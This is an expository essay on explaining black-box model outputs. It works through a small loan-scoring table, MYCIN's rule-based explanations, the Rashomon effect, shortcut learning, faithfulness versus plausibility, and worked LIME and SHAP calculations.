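# Explaining the outputs of black-box models: why learning from data makes it hard, and why there is no agreed standard

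## What it means to explain a model's output

To explain a machine-learning model's output is to say why the model returned that output for that input. For example, someone may want to know why a bank's model gave a loan application a certain score, or why a language model gave a particular answer. Usually they get only the output. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) complained that such systems map people's features to a class or a score "without explaining why". In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) trace attempts to provide explanations to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, and find that the field still has no agreed definitions.

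A model in this sense is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the facts on a loan form, and returns an output, such as a score. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule that connects the two. A trained model gets its rule by inductive learning, which means fitting a general rule to examples. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what this involves for neural networks. The architecture is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the dataset pairs inputs with the outputs that should go with them. The objective measures how well the network does on those examples, and the learning rule repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. When training ends, the parameters are fixed and the model is ready for use, but nobody has written down a reason for any of its outputs.

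### A loan model small enough to print

Suppose a bank has trained a model on its past loans. The model takes three yes/no facts about an applicant: low income (L), short credit history (H) and a recent move (M). It returns a refusal score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. These facts can combine in eight ways, so an eight-row table can list every score the model gives.

| Facts true of the applicant | Refusal score | Decision |
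|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | approve |
| M | 0.1 | approve |
| L | 0.7 | refuse |
| H | 0.7 | refuse |
| L and H | 0.7 | refuse |
| L and M | 0.9 | refuse |
| H and M | 0.9 | refuse |
| L, H and M | 0.9 | refuse |

An applicant comes in with all three facts against her. She scores 0.9 and the bank refuses her. Which fact was the reason?

A natural test is to remove one fact at a time and look up the new score. Removing a fact means setting it to its favourable value (an adequate income, a long history or no recent move). She scores 0.9 without L and 0.9 without H. Without M she scores 0.7, which is lower but still a refusal. So removing any single fact leaves the refusal in place, yet an applicant with none of them gets the loan. One could pick M, since it is the only fact whose removal changes her score. But an applicant with M alone scores 0.1, the same as an applicant with none of the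 three facts. Or one could blame L and H together, because removing both lowers her score to 0.1 and gets her the loan, although either by itself would have been enough for a refusal. Both answers are defensible, and the table gives no grounds for choosing between them.

No information is missing here. The table is a complete description of the model, and the question of the reason is still open.

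For real models, the table would be too large to write out, because each additional yes/no fact doubles the number of rows. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, requires more than 130 factors, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). If each factor were a yes or no, the table would have more than 10³⁹ rows. Most inputs can take more than two values, and the input to a language model is a whole text.

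### Secret models and complicated ones

A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. According to Rudin, this is either because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary and its owner keeps it secret.

The refused applicant cannot inspect the model because the bank keeps it secret. The model would fit on a postcard, but she sees only the row that applies to her. Such secrecy makes it hard to tell a sound score from an arbitrary one. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers received scores that differed by at least fifty points between the three major US credit bureaus. They remark that either the bureaus' systems had different undisclosed biases or the scores were highly arbitrary, but outsiders could not tell which.

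Disclosure would solve that problem, but the model would still be complex. Anyone with access to a neural network can record every parameter and intermediate value, and Simon and colleagues conclude that nothing about the learning process is hidden. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, meaning the way a great many simple parts interact. They are writing about the prospects for a general theory of training, but the point also applies to single outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that one explanation is always available for a network's output, namely a trace of the full computation on the input in question. The trace amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it is rarely a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For example, a record of several billion multiplications would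 not help a person understand why the bank refused her.

Sokol and Flach add that opacity comes in degrees and depends on who is looking. A proprietary system may be transparent to the people who built it, and a decision tree that a statistician reads easily may be incomprehensible to the customer it concerns. That seems right, and it means that calling a model a "black box" always means it is opaque to particular people, even when they aren't named.

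### Three questions in one "why"

When the applicant asks why she was turned down, she could be asking about the model, its training, or the world. These questions have different answers, and much confusion comes from answering the wrong one.

The question about the model is what about her form led to 0.9, given these eight scores and the model as it stands. Most explanation methods address this question, and it is what "explaining an output" ordinarily means.

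The question about training is why the bank ended up with this model and these scores. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made it precise by asking how a prediction would change if a given training example had been absent. Retraining the model once for every example would be far too slow, so they borrowed a technique from statistics that uses the trained model to estimate the effect of dropping an example. To check the estimates for a handwritten digit that a simple classifier had got wrong, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed them one at a time and retrained. The actual changes closely matched the estimates. For the loan applicant, an answer of this type would identify past borrowers whose defaults, years ago, pushed up the score for people like her. That may be true and important, but it would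 not tell her which of her own three facts counted.

The question about the world is whether the output is right. Will she fail to repay, and do short histories and recent moves have anything to do with why people fail to repay? Rudin notes that when researchers speak of explaining a model, they mean how the model works, not how the world works. A correct explanation of a model can therefore be wrong about the world. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an image classifier, built to tell wolves from huskies, that labelled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. The snow correctly explains the label, but it doesn't make an animal a wolf. The explanation is useful because it shows that the model relied on something other than the animal itself.

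Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that the better explanation depends on which of these questions is being asked. They compared two ways of computing feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the output. One method credits only the features the model uses, while the other also credits features correlated with them, even those the model was not given. For instance, the second method credited body mass index in a mortality model trained without it.

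Chen and colleagues then tried both versions on a loan model trained on records from a peer-to-peer lender. Each hypothetical applicant changed the features that the explanation ranked highest, setting them to the average value one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further when applicants followed the version that credits only the features the model uses. This makes sense, since changing a feature the model ignores cannot change its output. The second test was to find which genes drive a response to a cancer drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. The credit-spreading version recovered more of them. The applicant needs an explanation of the bank's model even if the model is poor, while the biologist uses the model only to learn about the disease.

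Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even an ideal explanation of a model would not amount to an explanation of the world. Testing a model's reliability compares its predictions with what happens, and testing an explanation compares the explanation with the model. Neither test compares how the model reaches its predictions with how the phenomenon works. So even if the eight scores forecast defaults perfectly, and someone explained them perfectly, it would not follow that moving house makes anyone default. Oh and Jin allow that such explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that other evidence backs them up. A good deal of scientific work with these methods depends on treating explanations of the model as explanations of the phenomenon.

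### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation of the model itself can be good in two separate ways. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was correct.

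A clerk at the bank might tell the applicant that her income is too low to carry the repayments. This explanation is plausible, since a sensible lender might reason that way, but it is a poor account of the model. The model has no information about repayments, and she would still have scored 0.9 with an adequate income. Reading her the whole table would be perfectly faithful to the model but probably wouldn't help her understand the result.

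A faithful explanation is also different from a good argument for the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, under which the correct reasoning for a task exists independently of any model, and a model may reach the same conclusion through different reasoning. A loan officer could give excellent reasons for refusing this applicant that have nothing to do with how the model produced the score.

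Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least have put the judge on guard.

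Some papers use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, but the word often has a narrower sense. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses it for how accurately a simple model imitates the outputs of a black box. A simple model can do this without representing how the black box produces those outputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that a person is high-risk because they are black. That rule would be a false explanation of the first model's predictions.

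More recent work often adds a further quality. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) considers utility alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps someone do what they are trying to do, such as deciding when to rely on the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reports that researchers have no agreed metric for faithfulness.

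### One output or the whole model

A local explanation covers one output for one input, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. The applicant wants a local explanation of why her score is 0.9. A regulator who suspects the bank of treating newcomers to the area unfairly wants a global one. Local explanations do not always apply to other cases, even in a model this small. The recent move adds 0.2 to this applicant's score, but it adds nothing for someone with no other blemish.

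An explanation is post-hoc if it is produced after training and doesn't come from reading the model itself. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its decision rule directly. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that post-hoc explanation gets harder the less access the explainer has. A bank's own engineers can inspect the model and its training data. An outside auditor may only be able to submit made-up applications and see the decisions, or may have only a fixed set of past decisions, perhaps without knowing every feature used to make them.

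### Five views of a good explanation

Researchers can accept all of these distinctions and still disagree about what explanation the applicant should get. Some approximate the model from outside by querying it on many inputs similar to hers and fitting a simple model to the outputs. Rudin would rather replace the black box with a model that people can read, at least where the stakes are high. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, aim to describe the computation itself. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the networks' internal representations and mechanisms as implicit explanations of their behaviour, which researchers still have to work out. People can also ask a language model for its reasons and get an answer in plain words, although *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* warns that the way these models are trained favours answers that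 sound right. Sokol and Flach judge an explanation by whether it produces understanding in the people it is for, given what they already know and what they need it for.

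## Why learning from examples makes explanation hard

Before learning from examples became the usual method, people who wanted a program to make expert judgements wrote its rules by hand. The program could then answer "why?" by printing the rules it had used. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, asked doctors about a patient's infection, worked out which organisms might be causing it and recommended drugs, using if-then rules that came from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then prints the rule it is trying to apply. Given that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, catching it outside hospital would be strongly suggestive evidence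 (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it belongs to the enterobacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the goal the rule serves, which is to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to find out where a fact came from. For the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN explained its steps with a simple mechanism. During a consultation, it stored each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal and whether each rule had succeeded. Each rule combined building blocks from a library of 60, and each block had a template for turning it into English. To explain a step, the program looked up the rule in its record and filled in the templates. The explanation was more or less automatically faithful, since the doctor was reading a translation of the rule that the program had run.

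The rules also had gaps. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students with them and finding that they explained surprisingly little. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken permanent teeth, but nobody had put that reason in the rule. Nor had anyone recorded why MYCIN should consider one hypothesis before another, and it often tried rules in the order people had entered them. Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but more than a decade later he thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. Someone puzzled by a rule could therefore at least ask the people whose knowledge it represented, although physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct.

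### Training scores outputs, not reasons

When a bank trains a model on past loans, nobody has written the rule and there is nobody to ask. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give the standard formula for the quantity that training tries to make small:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

N is the number of past files, xᵢ is the set of facts in file i, and yᵢ is what happened, for instance whether the borrower repaid. The model's output for that file is h(xᵢ), and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch between h(xᵢ) and yᵢ. The formula uses only the model's outputs, so two models that give the same outputs on every file have the same loss, even if they arrive at those outputs differently.

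This formula does not include reasons. If a loan officer noted in one file that the borrower stopped paying after losing a job, the formula would not use the note. The bank could train a model to write such notes as well, but each note would be one more output, which training scores by how well it matches the officers' notes.

MYCIN's 0.8 stood for an expert's judgement about how strong the evidence was. A parameter in a trained model has its value because that value, combined with all the other parameters, gave a low error on the examples. This explains how training set the value, but it doesn't answer the applicant's question about the model.

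### Many rules fit the same files

The examples usually fit more than one rule, so the data alone don't show which rule the model learned. Suppose that in the bank's 1,000 past files, low income (L) and short credit history (H) always occur together, so that every borrower has both or neither. Then "refuse if L", "refuse if H", "refuse if L or H" and "refuse if L and H" make the same decision in all 1,000 files. All four also refuse the applicant, who has a low income, a short credit history and a recent move (M). The rules differ only for people who have just one of L and H, and the files contain no such people.

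| Rule | Applicant with L only | Applicant with H only | What would get the refused applicant her loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse if L | refuse | approve | an adequate income |
| refuse if H | approve | refuse | a longer history |
| refuse if L or H | refuse | refuse | both changes together |
| refuse if L and H | approve | approve | either change alone |

The differences matter to her because a better-paid job would get her the loan under the first rule but not under the second. The bank's actual model makes the same decisions as "refuse if L or H", but nothing in the files favours that rule over the other three. A million more files of the same kind would not help. A single file from a borrower with a low income and a long history would count against two of the four rules, but the bank has no such file.

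These are only the rules that ignore M. Three yes/no facts allow eight kinds of applicant, and the files contain at most four of them. A rule can treat the other four in any way and still fit the files, so at least 2⁴ = 16 rules fit perfectly. With twenty facts there would be 1,048,576 kinds of applicant, 1,000 files could cover at most 1,000 of them, and at least 2 to the power 1,047,576 rules would fit perfectly. Training never searches through all of these. The form of the model excludes most of them, and the training procedure reaches some of the rest more easily than others. But then the choice between them depends on something other than the data, which may be as arbitrary as the random numbers from which training starts.

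The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that fit the data about equally well. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it as every model f of a given type for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

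where ε is a small tolerance that the researcher chooses. The loan rules that fit all 1,000 files belong to the set even when ε is zero. Computing the whole set is generally intractable for a neural network, so researchers train the same network many times and keep the good versions. *VAR* (2025) reports that complete lists have recently become possible for decision trees and for generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. People can read both of these kinds of model when they are small. So a readable model may also be one of many, and reading it does not show that the data required it.

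### How much the explanations differ

Laberge and colleagues began with artificial data for which they knew the true formula. The target depended in exactly the same way on two correlated features, x₁ and x₂. It also depended on a third feature, but not on a fourth. They trained five small neural networks, and all of them predicted well, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target with a standard deviation of 4.91. They then used SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, to explain each network's output for an input where all four features had the same value. For four networks, SHAP attributed more of the output to x₂ than to x₁. The order was reversed for the fifth, which was the second most accurate. Averaged across the networks, the attributions were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, which suggests a ranking that is not in the true formula. In all five networks, both features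 had larger attributions than the third.

Laberge and colleagues also fitted additive models to records of 1,446 houses. They accepted every model whose error was within a margin they considered negligible for houses costing between $50,000 and $500,000. The cheapest house, at $52,000, had no garage. In the best-fitting model, the lack of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price, but in some accepted models it raised the price. The researchers had already removed strongly correlated features, which they suspected would make such conflicts worse. However, the accepted models also differed in their predictions for this house, which ranged from $40,000 to $83,000.

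Apicella and colleagues looked for differences in explanation where the predictions agree. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, including spoken letters, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one pool only the starting weights varied, in another only the order of the training examples, and in another only the pattern of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. In a further pool, all three varied. Average accuracy hardly differed between these settings, staying between 92.7% and 93.1% on the clothing pictures.

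Apicella and colleagues then compared attributions between pairs of good networks, using only inputs for which both networks predicted the same class. They measured the share of top-ranked features that the two networks had in common. The spoken letters have 617 features, so the top 5% is about 31, and a score of 0.5 would mean that about half of those 31 appeared on both lists. They conclude that models with similar accuracy may rely on different features. On the three non-image datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap, while on the images it mattered less which source of randomness they varied. Larger Rashomon sets did not reliably show more disagreement.

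This work is still under peer review. It also compares attributions, and Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms, since the attribution method could account for some of the variation. They cite a 2022 study by Watson and colleagues, which found that SHAP and another common method gave significantly different explanations when the starting weights or the order of the training examples changed. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) reports that, when attribution methods are ranked by how much they disagree with one another, the rankings are very different for a fair number of models. A comparison of two methods on one model may therefore not hold for another.

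A much larger comparison deserves little weight for now. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports that in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, two models gave the same answer but ranked the features quite differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). The paper is a single-author preprint, and its theorem, which is meant to show that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists however much data there is, needs independent checking. "The same answer" also means only the same yes or no, so a refusal at 0.51 counts as the same as a refusal at 0.99, and it would be unsurprising if their explanations differed.

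SHAP's attributions depend only on the model's input-output function and the data used for comparison, so two models that gave identical scores for every possible input would get identical attributions. When exact SHAP values differ between two good models, each explanation can still be correct about its own model, because the models are different functions that agree on the data. The four loan rules likewise agree on the files but differ for applicants with only one of the two facts.

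How to handle this depends on whether the question is about the world or about the bank's model. Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting only statements that all the good models agree on. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes related methods that treat a feature's importance as a range across the whole set of good models instead of a property of one model. In the loan example, low income would range from having no importance (under "refuse if H") to having all the importance (under "refuse if L"). Such methods suit the question about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that explanations tended to be closer to the process behind the data when equally accurate models agreed more.

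But the bank refused the applicant with one particular model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should bring out, rather than hide, the differences between equally good models. For her purposes that seems right. A consensus that includes models the bank does not use can't explain why this one refused her. Here it would also be nearly empty, because neither her income nor her history counts under all four rules.

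### Shortcuts and proxies

When two things occur together in the training data, a model may come to depend on the one people did not intend it to use. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. It does well on similar pictures but fails on pictures from elsewhere, because it has learned to detect meadows and deserts. The animal and the background always occur together in the training pictures, so a rule about either one fits, as with the loan files. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the snow behind the wolf was another example.

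This also happens in medicine. Schirris and colleagues cite a model for detecting COVID-19 from CT scans that relied on technical artefacts, and survival-prediction models that picked up patterns specific to the hospital. In both cases, good results on the usual test data did not show that the models had learned anything about the disease.

Shortcuts make models less reliable and also harder to explain, because people tend to supply the reason they would expect, and high accuracy seems to confirm it. Schirris and colleagues examined a model that assigns risk scores to tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. From an earlier team's analyses, they drew up an explanation that a pathologist would find plausible: aggressive tumour tissue and invasion of the surrounding fat raise the score, while well-organized tissue and immune cells lower it. Then they moved a small window across images of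 the tissue, taking in a little more of one kind of tissue at a time, and watched how the score changed. Fat cells mixed in with tumour cells consistently raised it, as expected. Healthy glands often raised it too, which the explanation did not predict. Immune cells raised it in some places and were associated with low scores in others. These were informal tests on one model, but they show how a plausible explanation can be partly unfaithful to the model.

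Proxies are a milder version of the same problem. The bank's form has no question about job loss, but people who lose their jobs may have to move, so training could give weight to a recent move as a stand-in. "Because you moved recently" would then correctly explain part of the applicant's score, but she could reasonably find it baffling, and the table of eight scores doesn't show what the move stands for.

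### Features nobody named

In the loan model, every input has a name because the bank chose the categories. MYCIN's building blocks came with English translations. A neural network for images computes many intermediate numbers from pixels. Training shapes those numbers, and nobody labels them.

The features a network learns are not guaranteed to correspond to anything people have a word for. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, remarks in passing that a network can optimize its objective without learning the representations we would expect, but does not test this. The lack of a guarantee follows from the loss formula, which has no term for matching human concepts. How often the features of real networks fail to match is an empirical question, which researchers looking for explanations inside networks have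 to answer case by case.

When the features a model has learned have no names, an explanation that only points to part of the input is limited. Many methods for images produce a heat map of the influential regions, and Schirris and colleagues object to calling this map "the explanation". They compare it to looking at a mitochondrion through a nineteenth-century microscope, which showed a striped jellybean inside a cell but not its role in producing energy. Similarly, a heat map that marks the area around the cow would not show whether the grass, the colour green or the lack of sand made the difference.

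### Whether induction is the obstacle

Habaraduwa goes further and traces the trouble to induction itself. He starts from David Hume's problem that past observations never guarantee what comes next. A model fitted to examples has the same problem and may fail on any case unlike those in its training data. In his view, scientific theories do better because they are bold conjectures that scientists try to refute, as Karl Popper described, rather than summaries of observations. The best conjectures are also what the physicist David Deutsch calls hard to vary, meaning that one can't replace their parts and still account for the facts. The Greek myth that explains the seasons through the goddess Demeter fails this test because another deity would do just as well. General relativity, by contrast, predicted black holes before anyone had observed one.

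A trained model makes predictions but provides no theory of this kind. According to Habaraduwa, it leaves people with "yet another phenomenon that needs an explanation". He doubts that explainable AI can fix this while the field relies mainly on induction.

That phrase describes large neural networks well. People built the cancer model, yet Schirris and colleagues had to experiment on it as if they had found it in nature. But induction may not be what makes such models hard to explain. The bank could fit a small decision tree to the same 1,000 files and get a single rule, "refuse if income is low". The tree would also be a product of induction, but nobody would need an experiment to find out what it does.

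Additive models make the same point. Laberge and colleagues fit theirs with ordinary least squares, a method about as inductive as any, and observe that each feature's contribution is then readily available. SHAP and the other attribution method they study even give the same answer when both use the whole dataset for comparison. For the loan example, such a model might be

score = 0.1 + 0.3L + 0.3H + 0.2M

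where each letter is 1 if the fact is true of the applicant and 0 if it isn't. With the cut-off at 0.5, this model makes the same decision as the bank's model in all 1,000 files, and it gives the refused applicant the same 0.9. This time there is a clear answer to how much each fact contributed. Her income and her history added 0.3 each, and her move added 0.2.

The bank's actual model has no such answer because its facts interact. Low income adds 0.6 to the score of someone with nothing else against them, but adds nothing for someone who already has a short history. People can follow a few interactions, but the number of possible ones grows very quickly as facts are added. With twenty yes/no facts, an additive score needs 21 numbers, while there are 1,048,555 groups of two or more facts that could interact. Nobody could read a model that uses a large share of them, though a shorter account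 of it might still be useful. Even a short formula would be hard to understand if its terms were features that nobody has named. Learning from examples can easily produce a model that is large, full of interactions and built on unfamiliar features, but it doesn't have to. Hand-written models can also be hard to explain, since people can write more rules than anyone can follow.

Habaraduwa anticipates part of this objection. He points out that the cut-offs in a decision tree do not explain why a feature matters or how it causes the outcome, and that people who read the weights in a linear regression still have to come up with the explanation themselves. This is true despite the objection, but the missing explanation is about the world, not the model. A bank that reads "refuse if income is low" off its tree still does not know whether low income makes people default. MYCIN's tetracycline rule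 had a similar gap, but the missing explanation was already known in medicine and someone could have added it, whereas there may be no explanation yet for a pattern a model has learned from data.

One of Habaraduwa's examples suggests that fitting and explaining can work together. In 1801 astronomers lost sight of the asteroid Ceres after 22 observations, and Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by fitting an equation to those observations. Habaraduwa contrasts this prediction with Johannes Kepler's explanation of how planets move, but he also notes that the equation had six elements derived from Kepler's laws. The numbers Gauss fitted described an orbit because a theory had given the equation its form. The loan files come with no theory of why people default, so nothing gives the fitted numbers a similar meaning.

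Deutsch's test supports only part of the argument. "Low income" is easy to vary as an account of why borrowers default, because the 1,000 files would support "short history" just as well, much as another deity would fit the myth. But it is hard to vary as an account of what the tree does, because anyone who replaced income with history would wrongly predict the tree's decision for every applicant with only one of the two. Schirris and colleagues apply the same criterion to the cow and camel classifier and find that nobody could change "meadow" to "airplane" and still predict its outputs. So by Habaraduwa's own standard, people can have a good explanation of an inductively trained model even when the model does not explain the world.

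## The view that an explanation should approximate the model from outside

Schirris and colleagues learned about the cancer model by changing the images it received and watching its score. The first of the five views generalises this method. Someone who wants an explanation queries the model on many inputs, records how the output changes, and summarises the results in a form short enough to read. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works on a neural network, a thousand decision trees or a proprietary formula that accepts queries. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) criticises the approach but acknowledges its appeal, which is that it applies to any model, so nobody has to sacrifice accuracy to get an explanation. The bank can keep whichever model predicts best and use a separate program to explain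 its decisions.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. People can't read a complex model, so they need a simpler model that approximates it, usually called a surrogate model. A surrogate simple enough to read will not match a complex model everywhere, but a local explanation only has to match it near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, call this local fidelity and treat it as the minimum for a meaningful explanation. They concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

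### Fitting a small model around one input

Ribeiro and colleagues named their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It has five steps.

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. The model itself may use quite different features.
2. Make thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. For an image, this means greying out patches.
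3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model that uses at most K of the parts, choosing its coefficients to minimise the sum of weight × (model's output − linear model's output)².

The coefficients are the explanation. In 2016, explaining one output of a thousand-tree model with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop.

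For the refused applicant, the parts are her low income (L), short history (H) and recent move (M), and switching one off gives it its favourable value. There are only eight possible copies, so no sampling is needed. If all eight rows of the loan table have equal weight, the best linear fit is

score ≈ 0.20 + 0.35L + 0.35H + 0.15M

This formula gets all eight decisions right. The scores are less accurate. For the applicant it gives 1.05, while the bank's model gives 0.90.

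But equal weights ignore closeness, which is central to LIME. If D² is the number of facts changed, each change shrinks the weight by the same factor, which σ determines.

| Factor per changed fact | Intercept | L | H | M | Fitted score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 1/10 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.91 |

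As the neighbourhood narrows, the fitted score approaches the true one, but the main reason changes from income and history to the move. The order switches at a factor of one third. The narrowest fit mostly compares the applicant with people who differ from her in one fact, and removing the move is the only single change that affects her score. The same fit gives 0.57, a refusal, to someone with nothing against them, whom the bank scores at 0.1 and approves. Each row is a correct least-squares fit, so the mathematics of fitting can't determine which neighbourhood she should care about. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that in real uses the random sampling adds some further uncertainty.

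Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read directly. They trained two kinds on book and DVD reviews, with each prediction using at most ten words, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. Its accuracy on web pages about religion was only 57.3%. People without machine-learning expertise then used the explanations to choose words to delete, and the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on those web pages.

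The wolf classifier that relied on snow comes from the same work. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, on 20 hand-picked photographs, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations of its predictions, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The test was small and had no control group, and patches of an image can easily show this kind of flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues note that patches would miss other flaws, such as a model labelling sepia photographs as "retro", because no patch is responsible for the colour of the whole picture.

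### Dividing up the score

Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights were based on rules of thumb, and found a more principled choice in game theory. Lloyd Shapley had asked in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players who contribute different amounts. In Lundberg and Lee's version, called SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

The calculation compares the applicant with a reference applicant, say someone who scores 0.1 and for whom none of the three facts is true. Starting from the reference applicant, it makes the facts true one at a time and records how much each adds to the score. These amounts depend on the order, so the calculation averages each fact's amount over all six orders.

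| Order of switching on | L adds | H adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, H, M | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| L, M, H | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| H, L, M | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| H, M, L | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| M, L, H | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| M, H, L | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

The three values add up to 0.8, which is the gap between the applicant's 0.9 and the reference applicant's 0.1. In general, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

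φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With twenty features there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

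The case for this method is that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms, each of which seems hard to reject. The shares must add up to the whole gap (efficiency). A feature that never affects the score gets a share of zero (dummy). Two features that always have the same effect get equal shares (symmetry). If a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two models (linearity).

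The loan table shows why. Its eight scores are the same as those of this formula, where LH is 1 only if both L and H are true, and so on:

score = 0.1 + 0.6L + 0.6H − 0.6LH + 0.2LM + 0.2HM − 0.2LHM

H has no effect on the term 0.2LM, so it gets nothing from it. L and M have the same effect, so they get equal shares. These must add up to 0.2, so each gets 0.1. The axioms also divide every other term equally among its facts, and linearity requires adding up the results. Income gets 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.067 = 0.333, as before. Every such table has a formula like this, so once the reference is fixed, the axioms allow only one set of shares.

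Lundberg and Lee also showed that the coefficients of LIME's regression are the Shapley values if the regression uses a particular set of weights. They called this method Kernel SHAP. With three facts, the applicant and the reference get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match both exactly, and the six rows in between get equal weight.

Their own uniqueness theorem uses three properties and leaves out symmetry as redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that symmetry is needed. Always switching on the facts in the order L, H, M satisfies all three properties but gives income 0.6 and history nothing. Adding symmetry back repairs the theorem, but the faulty version still appears, for instance in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025).

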